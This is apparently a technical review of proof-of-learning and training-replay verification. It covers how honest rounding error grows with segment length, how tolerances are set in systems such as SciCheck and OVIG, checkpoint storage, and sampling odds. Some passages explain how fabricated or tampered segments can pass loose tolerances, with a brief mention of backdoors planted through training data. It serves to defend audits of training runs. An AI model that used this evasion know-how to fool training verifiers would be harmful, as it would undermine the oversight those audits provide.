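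The ResNet-20's improvement is harder to explain. If noise of any size eventually grows to the same ceiling, reducing it should only delay the growth. Smaller weights in the deterministic runs could have lowered the L2 error, but that would not explain why the cosine error also halved, since cosine distance ignores the overall size of the weights. The deterministic runs therefore did stay more alike, but it is unclear why.

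The one-step error is reported as 0.001, with an uncertainty just as large. It is also the largest error from 78,000 single-step replays, whereas each whole-run replay gives only one error. The typical one-step error may be much smaller, in which case the table understates how much the error of a typical replay grows.

Even so, 0.001 is a large error for a single step. It corresponds to an L2 distance of 0.07, or about 0.00014 per weight if the error is spread evenly over the network's 270,000 weights. Adjacent float32 numbers near 0.1 are only about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart. Part of the error may come from the checkpoints, because Jia and colleagues saved weights in float16 to halve the storage. Rounding to float16 can move a weight near 0.1 by up to 0.00003, even if the replay reproduces the training exactly.

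### Segments of 100 to 400 steps

Developers commonly save a checkpoint after each epoch, which is 390 steps here. For the ResNet-20, replaying one epoch at a time gave a scaled L2 error below the 0.569 from replaying the whole run with deterministic operations. The published plot for this network covers intervals up to about 400 steps, and its error axis ends near 0.6.

The corresponding scale for the ResNet-50 extends to 15, so at least one of the four distances apparently passed ten times its reference value within about 400 steps. Cosine distance could not have done so, because its maximum of 2 is only 2.4 times its reference value.

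The definition allows this even though whole-run errors are only 0.5 to 0.9. The reference distance compares finished models, while the maximum is taken over segments from anywhere in the run. If some weights are larger or less stable in the middle of training, two versions of the same segment can be further apart than two unrelated models are at the end. The scaled error can therefore exceed 1, and it doesn't have to rise with k.

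Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, repeated the measurement at k = 100 as a baseline for their attacks on the scheme. Their scaled L2 error was 0.033 for the ResNet-20 and 0.333 for the ResNet-50. One hundred steps are about 0.13% of the run, but the ResNet-50's error was already 41% of its whole-run error in the original experiment, and the ResNet-20's was 3.5%.

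Fang and colleagues point out that these baseline errors are about ten times smaller than the original ones. In their own tests, they could get errors that small only by creating and verifying the log on the same machine, so they infer that Zhang and colleagues did the same, which is a plausible guess. Changing the chip or software may matter more than changing the machine, since Chang and colleagues found almost the same divergence between two machines with the same type of GPU as on a single machine.

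Uncertainty about the machines makes the shape of the curve hard to determine. A one-step error of 0.001 would reach 0.01 after 100 steps if it grew in proportion to √k, and 0.1 if it grew in proportion to k. The ResNet-20's error of 0.033 lies between these values. But if a replay on a second machine has ten times as much error, the comparable figure is 0.33, which would mean the error grew faster than k.

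Zhang and colleagues also found that honest errors were usually larger early in training than later, which they attribute to the model converging. In many runs, the maximum error therefore probably comes from an early segment. A plot of the maximum against k shows the error in the worst part of training and may greatly overestimate the error in a late segment. Predicting the error from a particular checkpoint would require separate curves for different starting points.

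### The jump at a learning rate of 1

With segments of 12 steps, the learning rate had little effect on the error until the rate reached 1, where the error jumped. The error scales in the published plots extend to 10 for the ResNet-20 and 200 for the ResNet-50.

Twelve errors of 0.001 add up to only 0.012, so the steps must have multiplied earlier differences. An error that starts at 0.001 has to roughly double at each step to reach ten reference distances in 12 steps. Jia and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable at such a high learning rate, so that a tiny difference leads to distinct weights within a few steps. This fits the overshooting described earlier.

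The result shows how badly replay can fail, but it probably doesn't describe a run that anyone would want to verify. If two sets of weights are ten reference distances apart, at least one must be far larger than the weights of a normal finished model, so training itself was probably failing at that rate.

### The entropy theorem

Jia and colleagues also proved a theorem to explain why whole-run replay fails. It states that the entropy of the training process grows linearly with the number of steps. Entropy is the average amount of information, in bits, that it takes to specify which outcome occurred. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. In the theorem, the outcome is the entire sequence of weights during training. The proof has three premises:

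1. Once the batches and other random choices are fixed, each state depends only on the previous state and on hardware noise: Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηgₜ + zₜ.
2. The noise terms zₜ are independent and have the same distribution at every step.
3. The rule that leads from one state to the next is the same at every step.

Given Wₜ, the only uncertainty about Wₜ₊₁ comes from the noise, so each step adds the same entropy, H(z). From a fixed starting point, the path therefore has an entropy of

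H(W₁, …, W_T) = T × H(z)

With momentum or Adam, the first premise holds only if the state includes the optimizer state. The third premise fails when the batches or learning rate change, unless the state also includes the step number. But the proof doesn't need the third premise, because the entropies of successive steps still add up when the steps differ.

The second premise is more doubtful, since rounding errors depend on the sizes of the numbers, which change during training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include all the original researchers, call this premise "(over)simplified" in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They want a full description of how the noise is distributed throughout training and treat the best way to allow for it as an open problem. Even if the noise varied from step to step, the entropy of the path would grow roughly linearly if the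 average step added a steady amount of randomness.

The larger problem is that Jia and colleagues attribute the large whole-run error to the linear growth in entropy. Entropy depends only on how many paths are possible and how likely each one is, not on how far apart their weights are.

A single weight is enough to show the difference. Suppose that at each step, training multiplies the weight's distance from a minimum by a factor a, and a coin toss then moves it up or down by ε. The path reveals the result of every toss, so its entropy is 1 bit per step, whatever the value of a. After 100 steps, the path entropy is always 100 bits, but the typical distance between two such runs is:

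- about 1.6ε if a is 0.5, and it stays at that level
- about 14ε if a is 1, and it grows like √k
- about 43,000ε if a is 1.1, and it grows exponentially

The final weight can also have much less entropy than the path. If a is 1, a path of 1,000 tosses has an entropy of 1,000 bits, but the final position has only about 6 bits, because many sequences of tosses end in the same place. A verifier who compares two checkpoints sees only the ends of the path.

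Error can grow even without entropy. Suppose two types of chip each repeat their own results exactly but round differently. A run on either type contains no randomness, so H(z) is 0, yet the two runs' weights can differ after the first step and move further apart. The deterministic replays on two machines may be an example.

The measured errors don't grow linearly either. If the ResNet-20's one-step error had grown in proportion to the number of steps, the whole-run error would have been 78 reference distances instead of 0.955. The theorem does support the narrower conclusion that if every step adds fresh randomness, the chance of repeating a long run bit for bit shrinks exponentially with its length, but it can't be used to predict the error after 100 or 1,000 steps.

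### A fresh start at every checkpoint

Each replay starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so with a checkpoint every 390 steps, replay error can grow for at most 390 steps, even in a 78,000-step run.

The reset is complete only if the checkpoint is an exact copy of the trainer's weights and optimizer state. Saving the weights in float16 starts every replay with a small error. Except for very small numbers, the gaps between float16 numbers are 8,192 times as wide as those between float32 numbers of the same size. If differences grow by 1% per step, a float32 rounding error would take about 900 steps to grow as large as the initial float16 error.

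Because of the resets, a run can pass in every segment and still be impossible to reproduce as a whole. In the extreme case of the ResNet-20, the error at the end of each replay was at most about 0.001 reference distances when the verifier reloaded the trainer's weights after every step, but the final error was 0.955 when it never reloaded them.

The linear formula for small differences shows how both results can be true. Suppose a run has n segments, and let rⱼ be the vector of differences in segment j when its replay starts from the trainer's checkpoint. If the verifier replays the whole run without reloading, the final difference is approximately

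D = rₙ + Aₙrₙ₋₁ + AₙAₙ₋₁rₙ₋₂ + … + Aₙ…A₂r₁

where Aⱼ is the matrix that describes how segment j changes a small difference already present at its start. Replaying the segments separately measures each r but doesn't measure the matrices. Small errors could cancel, add up or grow enormously over the rest of the run. The approximation also fails once the differences are large.

In the theory of dynamical systems, a sequence of states is a pseudo-orbit if each state is close to where the system's update rule would send the previous one. The checkpoints of a training run form a pseudo-orbit if every segment between them passes replay. In some systems, every pseudo-orbit stays close to an exact trajectory, which may start from a slightly different state. Neural network training isn't known to have this property, so passing every segment doesn't imply that an error-free run from nearby weights would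 produce almost the same model.

This divergence may not matter for checking a training record. An honest trainer's rounding errors are a legitimate part of the run, and the verifier only needs to check that each saved state follows from the previous one. But the code, data and seed can't replace the checkpoints. If the trainer deletes the checkpoints, a full rerun may produce a model that differs from the original almost as much as an unrelated model would, even if the trainer recorded the original run honestly.

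### Later measurements and language models

Most later papers on replay schemes measure quantities other than the distance between weights as a function of k. Nguyen and colleagues divide the error by the distance the weights moved during a segment. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests intervals from 1 to 2,000 steps on the language model Qwen3 and notes that longer replays may need a looser limit. But it compares gradients, and a gradient difference can't be converted into a weight distance without knowing how the optimizer turns gradients into weight updates.

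The reruns by Chang and colleagues come closest to a curve for language-model pretraining. Each rerun amounts to a replay from the starting weights. At every stage, two models with different seeds should be about √2 times the size of their weights apart, which makes it possible to put the measurements on roughly the same scale as those of Jia and colleagues:

| Steps from the shared start | Approximate scaled L2 error |
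|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 |
| 100 | 0.014 |
| 2,500 | 0.85 |
| 69,369 (whole run) | 0.93 to 0.94 |

The error grew faster than the number of steps, both from step 1 to step 100 and from step 100 to step 2,500. After that, it could not grow much more. These figures come from a mix of short comparison runs and full reruns, all started from random weights, when the learning rate is usually still rising. They may not apply well to replays from later checkpoints, because sensitivity varied a lot between checkpoints in Liu and colleagues' small language model.

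Some language-model replays have had no error. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) reports replaying two training runs of 2,048 updates from their initialization seeds, one of them on a second GPU of the same type, an RTX 4090. The losses matched bit for bit, as did digests (short fingerprints) of the final weights and Adam state. If every operation gives identical bits, training has no difference to amplify, however unstable the run, so these replays don't show that error grows slowly.

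*ZOCheck* (2026) describes another exact match, in fine-tuning with a zeroth-order method, which estimates gradients from changes in the loss without a backward pass. Researchers interrupted one run once and another three times, restored them from checkpoints and hashed all the weights after every step. Both runs matched an uninterrupted run exactly. The hashes were necessary because matching loss curves don't prove that the weights are identical. The evidence for the restored image-model run in *Checkmate* was a matching loss curve, so its weights may not have matched exactly.

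There is less evidence from replays on different chip types. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a training run that moved from an A100 GPU to an A10 and back. Resuming on the other type of chip did not give bit-identical results, but the paper does not report how far the weights shifted.

No published curve appears to show how weight distance grows with segment length for a language model replayed from checkpoints throughout its run, or for the same segment replayed on several types of GPU. The image-model results are a poor substitute, since the scaled L2 errors of the ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 already differed by a factor of ten after 100 steps with the same batch size and number of epochs.

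## What the growth of honest error does to tolerance thresholds

A verifier who replays a segment has to decide how large a mismatch to accept. If honest replay always gives identical bits, the tolerance can be zero. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, exactly reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they needed no numerical tolerance. A replay on a different type of chip, or with operations whose results vary between runs, needs a tolerance above zero to allow for rounding differences, and deliberate changes can also fit within that tolerance.

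### The condition for a workable tolerance

Let E be the largest reproduction error among honest segments. Let A be the smallest error that would result from any deviation the verifier needs to catch. A tolerance δ separates the two only if

E < δ < A

Both E and A depend on the segment length k. Jia and colleagues used a version of this condition with a generous upper limit, requiring δ to be above the largest honest error in the run and below the reference distance between independently trained models.

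Fang and colleagues state the condition in terms of probabilities because honest errors vary from one replay to the next. A verifier might want to accept at least 99% of honest steps, which sets a minimum tolerance, and at most 1% of false ones, which sets a maximum. If the maximum is below the minimum, no tolerance meets both goals. For example, if 99% of honest errors are below 0.02 and 99% of false steps cause errors above 0.1, any tolerance between 0.02 and 0.1 works. If longer segments raise the threshold for honest errors to 0.15 while the threshold for false ones stays at 0.1, every tolerance either rejects too many honest segments or accepts too many false ones.

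The maximum tolerance is harder to determine than the minimum. A verifier can estimate honest errors by replaying honest runs. Fang and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed probability distribution for false steps, but a dishonest developer who knows the tolerance can choose a deviation below it. The verifier therefore has to decide which deviations would matter and how small they could be.

### How longer segments close the gap

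The one-weight formula for the growth of differences shows how quickly honest error can use up the available room. Suppose the verifier needs to catch a change 1,000 times as large as one step's rounding error. If the change comes in the last step of the segment, no later step can enlarge it, so A is the same for every segment length. Honest error builds up over all k steps, and it reaches the size of the change after the following number of steps:

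| Growth factor per step | Rounding errors | Steps until honest error equals the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | independent or constant | never |
| 1 | independent | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | constant | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | independent | about 500 |
| 1.01 | constant | about 240 |

The figures for independent errors describe a typical replay. The tolerance has to cover the largest honest error, which would reach that size sooner.

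Other deviations are easier to catch in long segments. If differences are growing, a change made early in the segment grows along with the rounding errors from the same steps, so it stays larger than those errors. If a developer skips the whole segment and saves the starting weights again, the error equals the distance training would have moved the weights, which usually increases with k. Longer segments weaken the check most against small changes made late in the segment.

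### The distance between independent models

A tolerance can look much stricter than it is when compared with the reference distance, which is the distance between unrelated models. For the ResNet-20, the reference distance was 71.4, and Zhang and colleagues' honest error over 100 steps was 0.033 of that. A tolerance of 0.05 reference distances, or about 3.6, is above that honest error and a twentieth of the reference distance, so it is safe by the original condition.

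The run had 78,000 steps, or 780 segments of 100 steps. Suppose the whole run moved the weights by about one reference distance, 71.4. If the weights moved in a straight line at a constant speed, each segment covered 71.4/780, or about 0.09. If the segments went in unrelated directions, as in a random walk, each covered 71.4/√780, or about 2.6. Both distances are smaller than the tolerance of 3.6, so a segment with no training would pass.

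These are rough estimates, because a path that doubles back can cover more ground in each segment. The movement also varies over a run. Many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes late segments move much less than early ones. A constant tolerance has to cover the noisiest segment in the run, and the same tolerance then applies to segments that hardly move. Fang and colleagues showed in experiments that fabricated segments could pass for this reason.

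Jia and colleagues also suggest setting the tolerance at the average size of a few training updates. This ties the tolerance to how far the weights move, but it is still too loose, because any update smaller than average would pass even if the developer had skipped it. They also mention that a law could prescribe acceptable tolerances. A single legal figure would be hard to justify, since they say the right value depends on the hardware, model, data, checkpoint interval and training settings.

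### The distance the segment moved

Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that scales with the update. Let g be the update in the developer's record, meaning the change in the weights over the segment, and let g′ be the update that the verifier gets by replaying it. The segment passes if

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

This limits how much the updates can differ in direction as well as in size. With α = 1, the difference between the updates must be shorter than either update. The difference is then the shortest side of the triangle it forms with g and g′, so the angle opposite it, between g and g′, is less than 60 degrees. This rule stopped every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not show that it was the best possible rule.

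*SciCheck*, published in November 2026, also measures error relative to the segment's movement. Nguyen and colleagues designed it for scientists who check one another's models. The scientist who trains the model posts the full recipe to a tamper-evident ledger, then commits to the checkpoints at the end of every epoch. The verifier replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest honest error in the verifier's own reference run. The verifier also compares gradient statistics from the two runs.

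The researchers tested three kinds of small network: a fully connected network, an autoencoder and a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs. *SciCheck* rejected every run in which they had altered gradients or training labels throughout. It also rejected every run with half its training missing, but accepted 2% to 4% of runs with 30% missing and 31% to 47% of runs with 10% missing. Most of the accepted runs passed because the random draw missed the fabricated part.

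Replay accounted for nearly all the detection. None of the statistical detectors could distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, because the fabricated records contained statistics copied from real training. The gradient statistics helped against strong tampering. One of them measures how consistently a step's gradient values have the same sign, and reversing a random fraction s of the signs multiplies this measure by about (1 − 2s)². The verifier rejected runs whose average on this measure fell below 40% of the reference run's. Reversing 30% of the signs reduces the measure to about 16% of its original value, which fails, but reversing 10% reduces it only to about 64%, and most such runs passed this part of the check.

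On the convolutional network, the replay tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the segment's movement. The tolerance was ten times the largest honest error in the reference run, so that error must have ranged from about 0.005 to 0.084. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to GPU convolutions whose results do not repeat exactly.

Even the tenfold margin did not prevent false rejections. The replay check rejected about 3% of honest convolutional runs, so each rejected run had at least one segment with an error ten times larger than any the verifier had seen. The complete system rejected 4.4% of honest convolutional runs and none of the honest runs for the other two kinds of network. At one model size, three honest runs failed the replay check, but none failed when the researchers trained new reference models for two control experiments. A single reference run therefore seems a poor guide to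 the largest honest error. A verifier could train several to get a better estimate, but each would be as long as the run under test.

The tolerance was also loose enough for a partly fabricated segment to pass. In one run, the verifier drew a segment in which the scientist had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. Its error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65.

That error is informative about how training moves the weights. If all 50 steps had been equally long and in the same direction, leaving out 15 would have caused an error of 15/50, or 0.30. If the steps had been in unrelated directions, the error would have been √(15/50), or 0.55, which is much closer to the measured value. Under this random-walk assumption, the tolerances allow the following:

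| Tolerance | Largest angle between saved and replayed updates | Missing steps that could pass, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3° | 0 |
| 0.65 | 41° | 21 |
| 0.84 | 57° | 35 |

Under the same assumption, one missing step causes an error of 0.14 in a segment of 50 steps, but only 0.022 in a segment of 2,000. A deviation of fixed size therefore becomes harder to detect on this scale as segments get longer, even if honest error stays at the same share of the segment's movement.

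The largest of these networks had about 500,000 weights, and each kind of network was trained on only one dataset. The researchers did not test records designed to defeat replay. The results show how widely a tolerance can vary between honest calibrations, but the values may not apply to larger models.

### Gradient differences, coordinate by coordinate

Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights. Their system, *OVIG*, is for customers who pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to saved states at fixed intervals, and a committee replays randomly chosen segments. Each replayed segment ends with two sets of weights, one from the provider and one from the replay. The committee computes the gradient at both, using the same batch, and records the difference between the two gradients for every trained weight.

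*OVIG* then summarizes these differences by their percentiles. It sets limits at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, for both the absolute differences and the differences relative to the size of the gradient. A segment passes only if all 46 values are within their limits.

An L2 norm would lose some of this information. Suppose a model has 10,000 trained weights and honest noise changes every gradient value by 0.01. The L2 norm of the difference is then 1. Changing a single value by 1 gives the same norm, so no limit on the norm can accept the noise and reject the single change. The percentiles do differ, because the highest is 0.01 for the noise and 1 for the single change.

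For large models, *OVIG* can check a random sample of the trained weights to save time, which makes changes concentrated in a few weights easier to miss. A sample of 200,000 from the 24.9 million weights in one test has a 0.8% chance of including any particular weight.

Comparing gradients also emphasizes the weight differences that affect the loss on the comparison batch, because a small weight difference d changes the gradient by approximately Hd, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. A difference of 0.001 changes the gradient by 0.1 along a direction with a curvature of 100, but by only 0.00001 along a direction with a curvature of 0.01.

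A change along a flat direction could therefore escape notice. It might still affect the model's answers to other inputs, since the comparison uses only one batch. For this reason, Su and colleagues aim to catch only deviations visible in the gradient.

### Calibration on ten types of GPU

To set the limits, Su and colleagues replayed honest training on nine types of Nvidia GPU and one from AMD. For each trained weight, they took the largest gradient difference across all the calibration segments and GPUs, then calculated the percentiles of these maximums. At every percentile, the limit is at least as high as the value from any single calibration replay. For use against tampering, they also multiplied the limits by three.

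They first tested the limits without this extra factor, on the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They calibrated on the first 100 steps and checked the next 3,000 honest steps one at a time. The highest false-rejection rate was 0.433%. At that rate, about 35% of honest runs would fail at least one of 100 checks if the rejections were independent.

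Honest differences were usually largest early in training. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the weights of their image networks. Calibrating on early steps therefore helps avoid false rejections later, but it gives later segments a looser tolerance than their noise requires. Fang and colleagues identified the same weakness in constant tolerances.

Su and colleagues then tested whether the tripled limits carried over to other conditions, again using segments of one step. The false-rejection rate was at most 0.1% when they changed which layers they trained or the maximum length of the text. It was zero for all nine pairings of calibration GPU and replay GPU across three GPU types. When they calibrated on mathematics problems and tested on a general instruction dataset, the limits rejected 1.1% of honest segments, but they rejected none when the two datasets were swapped.

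### An L2 threshold on the same fine-tuning jobs

*OVIG* rejected every segment in which the provider had taken a simple shortcut: leaving out part of a batch, reusing an old gradient, lowering the numerical precision or altering the input data. In segments of one step, the average gradient difference was about 700 to 2.4 million times the limit, depending on the model and the shortcut. These margins are so large that the cases give little guidance on how tight a tolerance needs to be.

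A harder test used tampering adjusted to be as strong as the verifier's limit allowed. The aim was to change the model's answers to 100 chosen examples. Su and colleagues compared the percentile limits with an L2 threshold on the distance between the weights, and the tampering succeeded against the L2 threshold at these rates:

| Steps per segment | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
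| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

It never succeeded against the percentile limits in these cases. The researchers had chosen the examples on which each model was closest to changing its answer, so the targets were the easiest available. They set the L2 threshold at the largest honest distance in the calibration runs, with no extra margin, but tripled the percentile limits.

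The L2 threshold became less effective as replays grew longer because it had to allow for more honest error. For Qwen3-4B, both methods stopped every attempt when segments had one step, although the L2 threshold allowed tampering roughly 100 times as strong as the other method did. By 2,000 steps, it allowed enough tampering to change every chosen answer. For ResNet-152, it already failed in most cases at one step, so shortening the segments could not have solved the problem.

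Su and colleagues turn the tolerance condition into a rule for choosing the segment length. The verifier sets limits on the false-rejection rate and on how strong tampering can be and still pass, then uses the longest segments that satisfy both limits.

### Measured quantity or slower growth in fine-tuning

The percentile limits did better than the L2 threshold on the same fine-tuning jobs, so the gap can't be explained by the possibility that fine-tuning enlarges rounding errors less than pretraining does. The ResNet-152 result at one step is the clearest evidence that the choice of what to measure matters, because the honest error had no later steps in which to grow.

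The comparison does not show which change helped, because *OVIG* replaces both weights with gradients and a single norm with percentiles. A fuller test would include the L2 norm of the gradient difference, the percentiles of the weight differences and an error scaled by the segment's movement, as in *SciCheck*. *OVIG*'s advantage might be smaller over a threshold that scales with each update than over a constant L2 threshold.

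Gradient percentiles are less certain to work over 2,000 steps of pretraining, because they do not prevent honest error from growing. If training makes a small weight difference 1,000 times larger in the same direction, the gradient difference also becomes about 1,000 times larger, and the limits have to rise with it. Growth from overshooting could be worse for this method, because it occurs along directions of high curvature, where a weight difference changes the gradient most.

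Honest error probably grew slowly in the fine-tuning jobs. The main Qwen3-4B test trained only one matrix in the model's last layer, with about 0.6% of the model's weights. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so the model's output was almost a linear function of the trained weights, apart from a final normalization. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, linear models were the ones in which a changed bit had no lasting effect. Honest error probably grew somewhat in the Qwen3-4B test, since the L2 threshold let through more tampering as the segments got longer. Training all the layers could make honest error grow much faster.

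Su and colleagues also trained about 1 billion of the model's weights, and the honest differences stayed within the limits. This suggests that the limits may not wrongly reject honest runs, but it does not show how much tampering they would allow. Su and colleagues caution that a calibration may become invalid after a substantial change in the model, training recipe, software or hardware.

Early calibration could also fail in pretraining. Liu and colleagues' small language model was most sensitive well after the start of training, at a point that varied with the seed. A verifier who calibrated on the first 100 steps would miss that period. Honest segments from the period could then exceed the limits, and raising the limits to accept them would leave more room for tampering in the rest of the run.

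## How far apart checkpoints can be

Honest error usually grows with the length of a replay, so it can exceed the tolerance if checkpoints are too far apart. Shorter intervals avoid this, but the developer then has to store more checkpoints. For some runs, there may be no interval that satisfies both the error tolerance and the developer's storage limit.

### The longest interval for a given tolerance

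Suppose each training step adds a rounding error of size σ, and the verifier accepts a reproduction error of up to δ. The longest safe interval between checkpoints is the number of steps k it takes for the accumulated error to reach δ. Each growth pattern worked out earlier gives a formula for k.

If the errors all point the same way and training does not enlarge them, they add up to kσ, so

k = δ/σ

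If the errors are independent, their typical total is σ√k, so

k = (δ/σ)²

If each step also multiplies the existing difference by e^λ, equal errors add up to σ(e^(λk) − 1)/(e^λ − 1). Setting this equal to δ and solving for k gives

k = (1/λ) ln(1 + δ(e^λ − 1)/σ)

The figures below are illustrations, not measurements. They assume that one step's error is a ten-thousandth of the tolerance, so σ/δ is 10⁻⁴:

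| Growth of the error | Longest interval | With a tolerance ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Steady addition | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| Independent errors | 100 million steps | 10 billion steps |
| Exponential, λ = 0.01 | about 460 steps | about 690 steps |

If errors were independent, the limit would be 100 million steps, which few runs reach. If errors grow by 1% per step, the limit falls to a few hundred steps, and loosening the tolerance tenfold adds only about 230 more. With the original tolerance, the limit is about 2,400 steps for a growth rate λ of 0.001, 70 for 0.1, and 25 for 0.33, the rate Danovski and colleagues measured in their iris network.

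Real limits would be lower, because the tolerance has to cover unusually large honest errors as well as typical ones. A fivefold margin would reduce the three limits in the table to 2,000 steps, 4 million steps and about 300 steps.

The first two formulas can badly overestimate how far apart checkpoints can be. With a tolerance of 0.1% of the size of the weights, the difference after one step in Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter reruns would allow 400 steps between checkpoints if errors add steadily and 160,000 if they are independent. But by step 100, the runs differed by twenty times that tolerance. A verifier therefore can't safely extrapolate from one step's error.

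A tolerance that scales with how far the weights move during a segment allows longer intervals. If that distance grows like √k, so does the tolerance, and independent errors never overtake it. Errors that grow exponentially still do, and in the example with λ = 0.01 the limit rises only from about 460 steps to about 800.

### Storage and the shortest affordable interval

With Adam, a checkpoint needs three float32 numbers for each parameter: the weight and its two running averages. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 84 GB per checkpoint. Over 100,000 steps, this adds up as follows:

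| Checkpoint interval | Checkpoints | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 100 | 8.4 TB |
| 100 steps | 1,000 | 84 TB |
| 1 step | 100,000 | 8.4 PB |

*TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, counts 14 bytes per parameter. The extra two bytes hold a 16-bit copy of each weight, which a verifier could recreate by rounding the float32 weights.

Leaving out the optimizer state would shrink each checkpoint from 84 GB to 28 GB, but *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats it as essential for restarting a run. If a verifier restarted Adam with both running averages and the step count at zero, the first update would move nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, whatever the original run did at that step. A replay also needs some much smaller records. Xia and colleagues save the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position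 in the data.

The available storage limits how close together checkpoints can be. With 20 TB, the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model could save a checkpoint every 420 steps, just under the illustrative limit of 460. With 10 TB, the shortest possible interval is 840 steps, so no interval would satisfy both limits.

Compressing the checkpoints can help, but if the compression loses precision, the replay begins with an error, as it does with float16 checkpoints. *BitSnap* (2025) describes a method that includes quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. In the example with λ = 0.01, a starting error 100 times as large as one step's noise would lower the limit from about 460 steps to about 390.

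The developer can also delete checkpoints during the run. In *SciCheck*, the scientist commits to each epoch's checkpoints by publishing a hash, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the checkpoints that aren't needed to check them. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that this reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. If the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model did this every 10,000 steps at k = 100, the current batch of checkpoints would take up about 8.4 TB, compared with 84 TB for all the checkpoints from the run.

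If the verifier checks a fixed number of randomly chosen segments and reveals the choices one epoch at a time, a dishonest scientist can wait until all of them have been revealed and then fabricate the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, so that earlier choices give no information about later ones.

In some schemes, a longer checkpoint interval reduces only part of the storage. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that also stores the values passed between groups of layers, and saving checkpoints less often doesn't reduce that storage. The method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) logs rounding decisions at every layer and step, so the log grows with the length of the run whatever the checkpoint interval.

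### Checkpoints that developers already save

Developers save checkpoints anyway, so that a hardware failure doesn't force them to start again. *BitSnap* gives a few hundred steps as a typical interval. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a pretraining project on 504 GPUs where the interval was 2.2 hours in one phase and 81.5 minutes in a later one. If a step took 10 seconds, these intervals would be about 790 and 490 steps.

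The project's engineers compared these intervals with a standard formula for keeping lost time low:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Saving a checkpoint took 18 to 31.7 seconds, and failures came 56.2 hours apart on average. With the longer saving time, the best interval between checkpoints is about an hour. The formula does not account for rounding noise, so a schedule that suits failure recovery may be too sparse for replay. A developer who only wants to recover from failures can also delete old checkpoints, whereas *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* would require developers to keep them until the verifier has inspected them.

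Jia and colleagues concluded that their image models needed no checkpoints beyond the usual one per epoch. But they compared the replay error with the distance between unrelated models, and a tolerance tight enough to reject fabricated segments might require more frequent checkpoints.

Some developers save checkpoints more often so that outsiders can check the run. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a 1.61-billion-parameter language model, along with checkpoints from every 100 steps of its pretraining. Their replays match bit for bit, so error growth doesn't limit how far apart the checkpoints can be. But if they were further apart, an auditor would have to replay more steps to get from a released checkpoint to a particular step.

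### Random draws and single altered segments

Verifiers usually replay only a sample of the segments. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier draws q at random, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is at least

1 − (1 − s)^q

The exact chance is slightly higher when the verifier never draws the same segment twice. With n segments, f of them false, it is

1 − C(n − f, q)/C(n, q)

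where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from n. For ten draws from 200 items, Xia and colleagues calculate a chance of 22.83% if five are false and 40.85% if ten are. The simpler formula gives 22.4% and 40.1%.

The number of draws needed to find widespread fabrication doesn't grow with the length of the run. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 draws give at least a 95% chance of catching a run in which 10% of the segments are false. This assumes that the scientist can't predict the draws and that every false segment fails its replay, which may not happen if the tolerance is loose.

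A single altered segment is much harder to find. The chance of drawing it is q/n, which was 1.5% to 12% in the *SciCheck* experiments. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the segments. One altered segment may be enough to do harm. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

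Verifiers can try to check suspicious segments first. Jia and colleagues check the largest weight changes to catch someone who joins two unrelated training records, which leaves one very large jump between them. In their example, checking one random step per epoch would find the jump only 1 time in 390, while checking the largest change in each epoch would always find it. They acknowledge that a cheat who knows how many changes the verifier checks can hide the jump behind enough large but genuine updates.

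Xia and colleagues drew most of the steps they audited from those with unusual changes in loss or unusual update sizes, and drew the rest at random. They set the number of draws to give a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, then compared the audit time with the time needed using purely random draws. The targeted audits took 49% and 67% less time in two tests where the trainer had raised the learning rate at some steps. They took 38% more time in a test with skipped updates, because none of the skipped steps ranked as suspicious. The researchers used their knowledge of the altered steps to choose the number of draws, so a real verifier could not count on the same savings.

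### Many short segments or a few long ones

A verifier who can replay 10,000 steps of a 100,000-step run could draw 10 segments of 1,000 steps or 100 segments of 100 steps. If every false segment fails its replay, the chances of catching different kinds of tampering are:

| Tampering | 10 segments of 1,000 steps | 100 segments of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One altered step | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 altered steps in a row | 10% to 19% | 65% to 69% |
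| 100 altered steps scattered at random | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

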